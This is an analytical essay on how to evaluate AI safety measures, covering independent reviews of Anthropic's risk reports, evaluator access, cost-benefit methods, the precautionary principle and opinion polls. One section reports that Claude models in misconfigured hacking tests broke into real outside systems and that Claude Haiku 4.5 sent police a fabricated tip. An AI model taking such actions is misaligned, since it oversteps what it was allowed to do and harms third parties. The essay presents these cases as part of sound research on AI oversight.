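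In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers at the evaluation organisation METR, assessed this section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was low as of July 2026, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. This matters for the next model because a good safeguard may still work on a more capable system, but limited ability no longer keeps the risk low once the developer overcomes the limit. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

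They had read the internal version of the report, and examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who relied on published documents, as Wang and colleagues did, would have formed too favourable a view. This is only one company and one safeguard, but it shows that a company's practice can be worse than its disclosures suggest, which is the kind of gap that matters most for safety.

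The review was fairly light because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report. They could assess Anthropic's description of its monitors but could not test the monitors themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR has reached mixed verdicts on another part of these reports, which covers the risk of AI automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February edition, judges that the company did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. For the August edition, METR had extensive internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that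 they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Such a threshold is also a safety measure, and it is ineffective if the company does not notice when it has been crossed.

### The test environments that were online

Developers test how well their models can hack by giving them simulated targets on computers cut off from the internet. They usually switch off the safeguards that would make a public model refuse, because the aim is to see what the model can do. This is reasonable as long as the computers stay isolated.

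Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that isolation failed in four tests of its Claude models. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet, and it broke into outside organisations' real systems. The same outside partner had built all four tests. Anyone who had asked whether the company isolated its hacking tests would have been told, in good faith, that it did.

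The company's first search for such incidents was also incomplete. An AI agent searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which the company thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. It is much better evidence than the first search, but it still depends on how reliably the initial scan recognises internet access and how reliably Claude judges the transcripts.

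Engineers did not carry out the isolation as planned, and the models' training did not stop them when the isolation failed. Anthropic at first blamed only the configuration error, in a letter to Congress that described the break-ins as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". According to Calvin's list, the company later retreated from this. In its September assessment, it judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real, although it found no attempt at concealment. An evaluator who checked only the network settings would have missed the failure in the models' training.

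A later case shows a fault in the plan itself. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to demonstrate how to use web pages. The model found a page about an unsolved killing, invented a tip and sent it to the police through an online form. The police system marked the message as spam. The instructions prohibited several sensitive actions but did not mention submitting forms, so following them more strictly would not have prevented the false tip. Anthropic has since restricted internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its controls work.

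### Access and independence

Researchers who study implementation depend on the people they study. The Medical Research Council advises evaluators to stay on good enough terms with those running a programme to observe it closely, while staying distant enough to be credible. AI evaluators have struggled both to get that close and to keep that distance.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get little time, information or access to a model. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Many evaluators have seen only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have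 caught the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do the work itself. But Anthropic's four incidents support the conclusion, since they happened during testing and were partly the fault of the set-up around the model.

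Anthropic and OpenAI have now promised to admit "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) gives the obvious caution in its title. The value of a clean report, like that of a failed red-team campaign, depends on how likely the evaluator was to find a serious lapse. If evaluators never raise false alarms and would catch nine serious lapses in ten, a clean report multiplies the odds against such a lapse by ten. If they would catch only two in ten, because the company chooses which teams they meet, it multiplies those odds by only 1.25.

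More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations have signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to control what they publish, disclose the terms of their access, have no other significant business with the company they evaluate, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, has a joint business group with Anthropic, and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo and METR. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice but thinks the agreements give less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,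 had pledged.

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the balance of power between evaluators and companies as lopsided. A conflict of interest should affect how much weight we give a finding, though it doesn't make the finding wrong. An evaluator who hopes for more work from a company has a reason to judge it favorably, so praise from that evaluator is weak evidence and criticism is stronger. METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring are somewhat more credible because METR published them even though the company had the right to stop publication.

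Redactions create a different problem. For its November review, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether important findings depended on the removed material. In a companion assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Readers know that evidence is missing and roughly how much it matters, but they have to rely on METR's account of what it showed.

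### When compliance is a fair proxy for effect

The main objection to all this evidence is that a company can complete its paperwork while the harm continues. Companies also have some say in what the paperwork covers. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), writing in the Yale Journal of Law & Technology, point out that the firms that make and sell AI also play a key role in designing and promoting its evaluations, which serve as marketing too. Such a firm can favour checks it expects to pass.

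The objection doesn't apply equally to every measure. Once trials have shown that a vaccine prevents a disease, a health service can judge a vaccination campaign largely by counting the doses it gives. Compliance is a good proxy there because other evidence has already established the effect. The same reasoning gives a simple estimate for a safeguard:

share of harm prevented = share prevented where the safeguard runs × share of potential harm that it covers

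Suppose good trials show that a filter prevents 80 per cent of the harm from dangerous requests where it runs. If the requests it screens account for 60 per cent of the total potential harm, it prevents 48 per cent overall. Coverage has to be measured by where dangerous requests go, which may differ from the share of products with a filter. If attackers find a product without one and move there, coverage could fall to 20 per cent. The filter would then prevent only 16 per cent of the potential harm, even though the company's compliance record hadn't changed.

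The version in use must also be close to the one that researchers tested, and the record of compliance should come from somebody with no stake in it, or from logs that staff can't easily alter. Few AI safety measures yet meet all these conditions. Isolating a test computer comes close, because an agent with no connection to the outside world can't break into another company's servers over the internet. An engineer who tries to reach the internet from inside the test environment, and fails, has good evidence that the measure is working. Publishing a safety framework falls far short, because it can reduce harm only if staff follow the framework and the measures in it work. Proof that a company has published one is therefore very weak evidence that anybody is safer.

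## How should costs be measured and set against benefits?

A safety measure can work and still be a poor choice, because the same money might have prevented more harm elsewhere. Evaluators have three ways of bringing in costs. Cost accounting adds up what a measure uses and what people lose because of it:

total cost = staff time + computing + losses to users and other people

Cost-effectiveness analysis compares the measure with an alternative, which may be doing nothing, and leaves the harm in its own units:

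cost per unit of harm prevented = (cost of the measure − cost of the alternative) / (harm the measure prevents − harm the alternative prevents)

Cost-benefit analysis also puts a price on the harm:

net benefit = harm prevented × value of preventing one unit of harm − total cost

The chatbot warning cut the share of users losing money to scammers from 3 to 1.5 per cent, which prevents 15,000 losses a year among a million users. If the warning costs $600,000 a year, each loss prevented costs $40. If the company could instead pay staff $1.5 million a year to check suspicious conversations and prevent 20,000 losses, the average cost would be $75, and the extra 5,000 losses prevented would cost $180 each.

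If a typical victim loses $500, the checks are the better choice, even though the warning looks like better value. The checks have a net benefit of $8.5 million, compared with $6.9 million for the warning, because paying $180 to prevent a $500 loss is worthwhile. The company can use cost-effectiveness analysis to find the cheapest way to reach a given target, but not to decide how ambitious the target should be.

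### What a measure costs, and who pays

| Cost | Who bears it |
|---|---|
| Staff and computing | The developer at first, then its customers or investors |
| Refused legitimate requests | Users, such as a vaccine researcher whose question a filter blocks |
| Delay | The developer, and people who would have benefited sooner |
| Lost competition | Start-ups, and customers with less choice or higher prices |
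| Risk moved elsewhere | People in other places or using other products, who may have had no say |

A company's accounts show the first cost clearly and the others poorly or not at all. Suppose a filter wrongly refuses 1 in 1,000 of 2 billion legitimate requests a year, and each refusal wastes a dollar's worth of the user's time. Users lose time worth $2 million a year, but the company's accounts don't record this loss because the company doesn't pay for it.

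The harm from a delay should be measured by the benefits lost while it lasts, but people often overstate it by counting everything the product would ever achieve. If a medical AI system would save 1,000 lives a year and a safety review delays it by three months, about 250 lives are lost, which is still a large loss if the review finds nothing.

Lost competition is harder to measure. Law & Liberty's *AI's Future*, an essay that opposes licensing AI companies, predicts that investors would avoid start-ups that might be refused a licence. Established companies, it argues, would know how to handle the regulator and could lobby it to keep rivals out. The essay also expects licensing to help America's adversaries by slowing American research. If so, licensing would move some of the risk abroad rather than remove it.

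Some costs to a company are not costs to society. The economist Charles Jones has suggested taxing GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, to pay for safety research, according to Stanford GSB (2026). The tax itself only moves money from chip buyers to the government. The cost to society is the researchers' time, which they could have spent on something else, plus any useful computing that the tax discourages.

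A safety measure can also save its developer money. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) defines the net benefit of AI as its gains minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption, and argues that firms and countries that manage those risks well could overtake the early leaders. An analyst who counts only the cost of safety staff would miss these benefits. However, the argument rests on scenarios, so it shows how safety could pay for itself but not how often it does.

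### Official estimates

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it estimated the cost of complying with the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose between job applicants. For an average system costing about €170,000, it expected the supplier to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification, together 5 to 9 per cent of the system's price. Where a person had to oversee the system, the organisation using it would also spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on staff time.

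The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours lighter regulation of technology, published a far larger estimate that summer. It estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20 per cent. A small company with a high-risk product could pay up to €400,000, much of it to set up a quality management system.

Both sides drew on the same background study, which the Commission had ordered. Some of its researchers objected that the think tank had applied an overhead of up to 17 per cent, meant for high-risk systems, to AI spending generally. The study estimated that only 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems would be high-risk. If a tenth of spending goes on such systems, a 17 per cent overhead on them adds 1.7 per cent to the total.

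They also objected that 17 per cent was a maximum, for a company that was not already doing any of the required work. A medical device maker has a quality management system whether or not the AI Act exists, so its cost should not be counted as a cost of the Act. Costs, like effects, should be measured as the difference from what would have happened anyway. Companies know best what they would have done, but those that dislike a rule have a reason to exaggerate its cost.

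The estimated cost of a rule can depend heavily on its scope. California's privacy agency first estimated that its rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits would cost businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year. In 2025 it narrowed the rules, partly by changing the definition of automated decision-making, and its estimate fell to about $1.2 billion. Both figures include the cybersecurity audits, so only part of each is a cost of regulating AI.

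These estimates provide little information about safeguards against catastrophe. The EU added its rules for general-purpose models after the Commission's assessment, and California's privacy rules concern decisions about jobs, loans and the like. Compliance estimates also omit most of the costs in the table above, such as legitimate requests refused.

### A break-even calculation

An analyst who is unsure of a measure's benefit can turn the question round and ask how large the benefit would have to be to cover the cost. The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists. Suppose that safeguards reversed the whole of that increase, 1.2 percentage points, and that the epidemic would kill exactly 100,000 people. Valuing each life at $10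 million gives

expected lives saved per year = 0.012 × 100,000 = 1,200

expected benefit per year = 1,200 × $10 million = $12 billion

Now suppose that the safeguards cost society $3 billion a year, an invented figure that covers everything from engineers' wages to refused requests.

| Cut in the yearly chance of an epidemic | Expected lives saved | Benefit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 percentage points | 1,200 | $12 billion | +$9 billion |
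| 0.12 percentage points | 120 | $1.2 billion | −$1.8 billion |

The break-even point is

reduction needed = yearly cost / (deaths × value per life) = $3 billion / $1,000 billion = 0.3 percentage points

Better cost data would not change either verdict unless the $3 billion estimate was badly wrong. The safeguards in the first row would still be worth having if the true cost were 50 per cent higher, and those in the second row would still not be worth having if it were 50 per cent lower. The risk forecasts are uncertain by far more than 50 per cent. In the institute's later survey, the middle half of answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, so a safeguard that halves the risk could be worth anywhere from $25 million to $5 billion a year. Spending money on a more precise cost estimate would therefore be mostly wasteful until somebody narrows the forecast.

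The calculation leaves out illness, closed schools and lost output, all of which would raise the benefit.

### Pricing lives, distant losses and extinction

The $10 million figure comes from how people behave when risks are small. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. This does not mean that anyone would accept $10 million to die. Richer people can pay more to avoid the same risk, so figures calculated this way are higher in rich countries. An epidemic would kill people in many countries, so an analyst has to decide whether to value their lives equally, which is a moral choice that data cannot settle.

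Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies the US figure to the whole population. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over two decades, that value could justify spending about 5 per cent of GDP every year. In most scenarios in Jones's fuller economic model, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP is justified even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight.

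For comparison, Jones notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. That shows the country was willing to make the sacrifice, which is weaker than showing that it was right to. The 5 per cent figure also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk, as Jones acknowledges. If it removed only a tenth of the risk, it would be worth about 0.5 per cent of GDP a year.

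Analysts usually count a future loss for less than the same loss today, a practice known as discounting:

present value = future loss / (1 + r)ᵗ

where r is the yearly discount rate and t the number of years. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is a loss of $1 trillion at $10 million a life. If it happens in 50 years, its present value is $228 billion at a rate of 3 per cent and $34 billion at 7 per cent, the two rates that US agencies have traditionally used. For an epidemic in 2028, the choice of rate hardly matters. For a disaster late in the century, it can decide the answer on its own.

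One reason to discount future costs and benefits is that people will probably be richer later, so a dollar will matter less to them. That doesn't seem to be a reason to give their deaths less weight. Law & Liberty accepts that we owe our grandchildren equal concern. It opposes regulating AI for existential risk for now because, it argues, regulators can't yet tell how a distant threat would arise.

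The method works even less well for very large losses. Eight billion deaths at $10 million each come to $80,000 trillion, several hundred times the world's yearly output. Nobody could pay that, and the $10 million figure is based on what people will pay to reduce tiny risks to individuals while the rest of society carries on as before. Extinction would also prevent all future lives, and economists disagree about whether and how to count those.

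When the loss is that large, tiny probabilities determine the result. A measure that cut the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth $80 billion. Anyone who favours a policy can claim a reduction of that size, and an opponent can just as easily claim an equal increase, perhaps because the policy helps a reckless rival. The calculation then gives a huge benefit or a huge loss depending on which guess the analyst enters.

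### Does cost-benefit analysis belong here at all?

In *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022), the legal scholar John McGinnis weighs AI's benefits against its risks and concludes that it should be left alone for now, calling the case against regulating it for existential risk "overwhelming". He argues that AI already brings large benefits, while experts disagree about whether it threatens humanity's existence. He also argues that regulators could not tell which lines of research were dangerous, that national rules might strengthen rogue states, and that an international ban would be almost impossible to verify. He would instead subsidise AI that poses no existential threat, partly to learn more about the dangers.

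Law & Liberty argues that officials will tend to refuse licenses too often, because they will be blamed for licensing a harmful product, while hardly anybody notices a useful company that never got started. Dickinson and Frazier (2025) similarly consider lawmakers far more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting too long.

These arguments are persuasive against requiring a licence for AI research in general, but much weaker against filtering questions about dangerous viruses or requiring DNA orders to be screened. Those measures leave most of AI's benefits intact and block a route to disaster that biologists can already describe. The premise that the danger is remote is also harder to defend now that AI has matched virologists at laboratory troubleshooting and OpenAI's models have broken into Hugging Face.

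The opposing view starts from the precautionary principle. In its best-known form, from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, the principle is that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the principle now applies beyond the environment and obliges states to act on the risk of human extinction from AI. They would also require developers to show that their products are safe before selling them, but concede that this reversal of the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support.

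Druzin and colleagues stress the words "cost-effective" in the Rio Declaration, under which governments should choose cheap ways of reducing a danger but need not prove that the benefits exceed the costs. This only partly answers McGinnis because, as with the scam warning, the target for a cost-effectiveness analysis has to come from somewhere else. The analysis can show that screening DNA orders lowers the risk of an epidemic more cheaply than closing laboratories, but not whether a government should then close the laboratories as well.

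Strong versions of the principle also have a problem because regulation can itself create danger. If AI would speed up vaccine development, a rule that slows AI also creates an uncertain risk of catastrophe, so the principle would forbid the rule. Under a more modest version, defended in a Lawfare piece, regulators need not wait for exact probabilities, but they might still reject a rule if the uncertain benefits of the innovation it impedes are likely to exceed the uncertain harms.

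The legal scholar Cass Sunstein stands between the two camps, and both cite his book *Laws of Fear*. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), he accepts the weak form of the precautionary principle as sensible. The dispute is over what to do when nobody can assign probabilities, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. One candidate is the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

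In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case a "terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it is likely to leave people worse off. He finds it attractive in a few special conditions. In some of them, the worst case is so bad, or so likely, that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend eliminating it anyway. Knightian uncertainty, where the probabilities of outcomes are unknown, is the condition in which the rule can guide a choice that ordinary analysis cannot. Even there, he warns in a later article, *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the rule has serious problems if removing the worst case would be very costly, create new uncertain risks, or sacrifice large benefits, including possible "miracles".

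For example, the $3 billion safeguards break even if they cut the yearly risk by 0.3 percentage points. If experts can say only that the cut is between 0.5 and 2 points, the safeguards are worth having, and if the range is 0.01 to 0.1 points, they are not. Neither conclusion requires a probability for each value in the range. The answer is unclear only when the range includes values both above and below 0.3, such as 0.05 to 2. A regulator could then reasonably pay for the safeguards as a precaution, since $3 billion is small compared with a $1 trillion disaster. The same reasoning would not justify stopping all AI research, because the loss might include cures for common diseases.

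Druzin and colleagues read Sunstein as supporting their position, and he does support low-cost measures against a plausible catastrophe. But in his later work he asks regulators to compare, at least roughly, what they gain with what they give up, so that work gives less support to costly restrictions than Druzin and colleagues suggest.

### When a safety rule makes products less safe

All these calculations so far have assumed that a safeguard lowers the risk by some amount, large or small. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use a mathematical model to show that a rule can do the opposite. In the model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system and makes it safe to some level. A specialist company then adapts the system, for medicine perhaps, and can add more safety. Safer products earn more, and the two companies share the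 revenue. In the simplest version,

developer's profit = s × final safety − (safety added by developer)²

specialist's profit = (1 − s) × final safety − (safety added by specialist)²

where s is the developer's share of the revenue. The squares mean that each extra bit of safety costs more than the last. With equal shares and no regulation, each company adds 0.25, the point at which a little more safety would cost it as much as it earned. The final product has a safety level of 0.5.

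Suppose a regulator now requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49. The product is already safer than that, but the developer now knows that if it adds no safety, the specialist will have to meet the requirement alone or leave the market. The specialist complies because it can still make a tiny profit.

| Minimum safety required by law (equal revenue shares) | Developer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
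|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 from the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 from the developer, 1 from the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The weak rule makes the product slightly less safe and eliminates nearly all the specialist's profit, while the developer gains less than a third of what the specialist loses. If the companies renegotiate their shares after the rule is announced, as Laufer and colleagues allow in their version of the example, the developer gets about 88 per cent of the revenue and the specialist makes no profit. Safety can fall further than the table shows. With equal shares, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to that minimum, so a minimum of 0.38 would reduce it by almost a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer earns more by continuing to contribute.

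Laufer and colleagues prove that the effect extends beyond these numbers. In this simple version of the model, whenever both companies receive some of the revenue, there is a minimum for specialists, slightly below the unregulated level, that reduces safety.

Minimums for both companies have the opposite effect. In the last row of the table, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. An agreement alone could not have achieved this, because once the developer had done its part, the specialist would earn more by adding less than it had promised. The law makes each company's promise believable, which may help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation.

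The model shows that regulation can backfire, but it can't show how common this is. It assumes that everyone obeys the rules and that customers pay more for safer products. Harm to outsiders, such as the victims of an epidemic, does not affect the companies' profits. Still, the result is a reason for caution about a popular compromise, regulating the uses of AI lightly and not regulating the developers of general-purpose models.

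A cost-benefit analysis can allow for such effects by including outcomes in which the measure does harm. Suppose the $3 billion safeguards have a 70 per cent chance of cutting the yearly risk of an epidemic by 0.6 percentage points, and a 30 per cent chance of raising it by 0.4, perhaps because model developers leave safety to the companies that use their systems. The expected reduction is

0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.3 percentage points

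and the safeguards only just break even. An analyst who treated the bad outcome as no effect would have calculated a reduction of 0.42 points and reported a net benefit of $1.2 billion a year.

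## Whose views count, and what are they evidence of?

A cost-benefit analysis needs some figures that only people's judgements can supply. Suppose that North Bank's voice detector prevents 90 frauds a year but also cuts off 3,000 honest callers whom it mistakes for machines. The detector is worth having only if a fraud is at least 33 times as bad as a wrongly ended call (3,000 / 90), and the bank's records can't settle whether it is. The bank could ask its customers, but their answers might be evidence of four different things:

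- "The detector cut me off three times in May" reports a fact that the customer was well placed to know. The bank can check it against its call logs.
- "I would rather risk a fraud than be treated as a machine" is a judgement of how much two outcomes matter.
- "People will close their accounts over this" predicts that customers will resist the measure. The number of closed accounts will show whether the prediction was right.
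- "You should have asked us first" concerns the legitimacy of the decision, meaning whether the bank was entitled to make it in the way it did. Records can show whether the bank asked, but not whether it had a duty to.

Two customers could agree on every fact about the detector and still disagree about keeping it, because one thinks a fraud is 100 times as bad as a wrongly ended call and the other thinks it is ten times as bad. The bank could not prove either of them wrong with logs or a trial. Facts can still change customers' views on keeping the detector. Someone who believed it stopped 900 frauds might reconsider on learning that it stops 90. The bank can also test whether customers mean what they say by letting them switch the detector off, although it would learn only what they value, not whether they are right to value it.

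Whose view counts therefore depends on the question. One engineer's report of seeing staff switch the detector off is better evidence than a thousand customers' assumption that it was on. But the engineer has no more authority than any single customer on how bad it is to be cut off, and perhaps less if the engineer never calls the bank.

### The developers who felt faster

People know what happened to them, but they can't observe what would have happened otherwise, so they can misjudge an effect. A trial of AI programming tools shows how wrong they can be. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI.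 A random draw with even odds then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They used the tools available from February to June 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

| | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
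| Measured result | +19% |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the developers believed it had taken 80. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2 to 39 per cent. After months of experience, the developers' estimate was barely more accurate than their forecast.

The measured result also relied on the developers, who reported how long they spent on each task. They knew the times because they had done the work, but estimating the effect from those times required random assignment.

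METR (2026), which ran the trial that found the slowdown, believes that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but it considers its new data too unreliable to show by how much. The data come from a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18 per cent less time on tasks with AI (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). The 47 newcomers took 4 per cent less (interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks these figures understate the gain. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse.

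For a survey published in May, METR (2026) also questioned 349 technical workers. Their median answer was that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. Looking back, they put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025, when the first trial was finding a slowdown. The two results don't strictly conflict, since the survey covered different people and asked about value instead of time. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect the work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

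The same caution applies to people who carry out safety measures. Someone who spends all day approving an AI agent's actions may believe that this prevents accidents, but only a comparison can show whether it does.

### How far to trust a finding from interviews

Suppose a researcher reviews five interview studies and concludes that engineers are reluctant to report safety concerns just before a product launch. Health researchers developed GRADE-CERQual to judge such conclusions (CERQual stands for Confidence in the Evidence from Reviews of Qualitative research). It rates each finding separately, and the same study may support both a strong finding and a weak one. Confidence starts high and drops to moderate, low or very low if assessors have serious concerns about any of four components.

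| Component | What assessors ask | A possible concern about the engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Methodological limitations | Did the studies have flaws in their design or conduct? | Managers chose whom the researchers could interview |
| Coherence | Does the finding fit the data, including cases that point the other way? | In one study, engineers reported more concerns before a launch |
| Adequacy | Are the data rich and plentiful enough? | Most of the engineers gave one-line answers |
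| Relevance | Do the studies match the setting in question? | Four of the five studies took place in banks |

Assessors combine the four by judgement, not by a formula, and write down their reasons. Two teams can therefore reach different ratings, but a reader can see where they disagree. Only one of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed about uplift trials worked at an AI company, so using those interviews to describe AI companies' own trials would raise a concern about relevance.

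A high rating means the finding probably represents the engineers' experience fairly. It is not evidence of what share of engineers keep quiet, or of whether their silence leads to accidents. That matters less for some purposes. For example, a company that wants to know how its reporting system could fail can learn a lot from one detailed account.

### What the polls asked

Polls can show how many people hold a view if the sample is good and the question is fair. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which draws on a randomly selected panel, is a useful baseline for American opinion. The survey asked 1,320 adults in June and July 2026 whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Sixty-eight per cent said too little, 8 per cent too much and 22 per cent about right. The question didn't mention any particular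 rule or any cost.

Small differences in the answers a poll offers can matter. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) recorded 63 per cent saying "too quickly", 19 per cent "about the right pace", 2 per cent "too slowly" and 16 per cent "not sure". An AP-NORC poll in October, covered in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), found 64 per cent saying "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow", leaving almost nobody unsure. The share who think AI is moving too fast is almost the same in both polls, but the combined share for the other two views rises from 21 to 35 per cent. Opinion may have shifted in the eight months between the polls, but people who would have chosen "not sure" may also have settled for "about right".

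Naming a drawback of regulation can matter more. In May, Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters which should come first in regulating AI, and 80 per cent chose protecting public interests while 19 per cent chose promoting innovation. In March, Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026) asked which was the bigger risk, letting companies develop AI "with limited government regulation" or imposing strict rules that "might allow countries like China to become the world leader in AI development". Limited regulation was the bigger risk for 43 per cent and strict rules for 33 per cent, while 23 per cent were unsure. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that voters consistently choose regulation even when the question warns that America could lose its lead.

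The alternative offered in a poll question can even reverse the result. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels, who answered a series of forced choices on 10 and 11 June. One option was a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than today's until research shows it would be safe. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 to 17 per cent, but preferred compulsory safety measures for the most advanced models to the ban by 66 to 21. The poll could therefore be accurately reported as showing either that most voters would ban more powerful AI or that only a fifth would. Support for the ban differed by 42 points between the two questions, ten times the stated margin of error, which covers only random sampling error.

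Questions that mention no drawback get the most agreement. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), 86 per cent agree that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", but the question doesn't mention what one would cost or whether anyone can build it. The institute is not a neutral pollster, since it campaigns for "a more cautious path", according to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*. Critics of regulation also object to loaded questions. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, attacks another firm's AI poll for a question that assumes the economy is "already rigged for the elite". The AI Policy Institute published every question in full, so readers can at least judge the wording for themselves.

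The results of a conjoint experiment depend less on the wording of one question. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed pairs of invented regulatory proposals to 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. The proposals varied in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. The researchers estimated each feature's effect by comparing how often people chose proposals with each version of it. Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, about four times the gap for either of the other features. This preference is clear, but it looks less like a consensus than Fox's 80 to 19.

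The averages hide some differences between countries and social groups. In China, the preference for safety was not statistically significant (P = 0.072). Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by companies. People with high incomes, a good education and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than others did. Senior officials and company executives tend to belong to this group, so they may misjudge what the public wants if they consult mainly people like themselves.

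Support in a poll is weaker evidence of how people will behave. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters, of whom 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6 per cent ranked it among their top two issues. A politician could reasonably conclude that few votes depend on it. Attitudes can also change quickly. In the four months between the Annenberg Public Policy Center's two surveys, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 per cent. How people respond once a rule takes effect is better evidence of whether they accept it. After Italy blocked ChatGPT, for example, Italians turned to tools for evading internet blocks.

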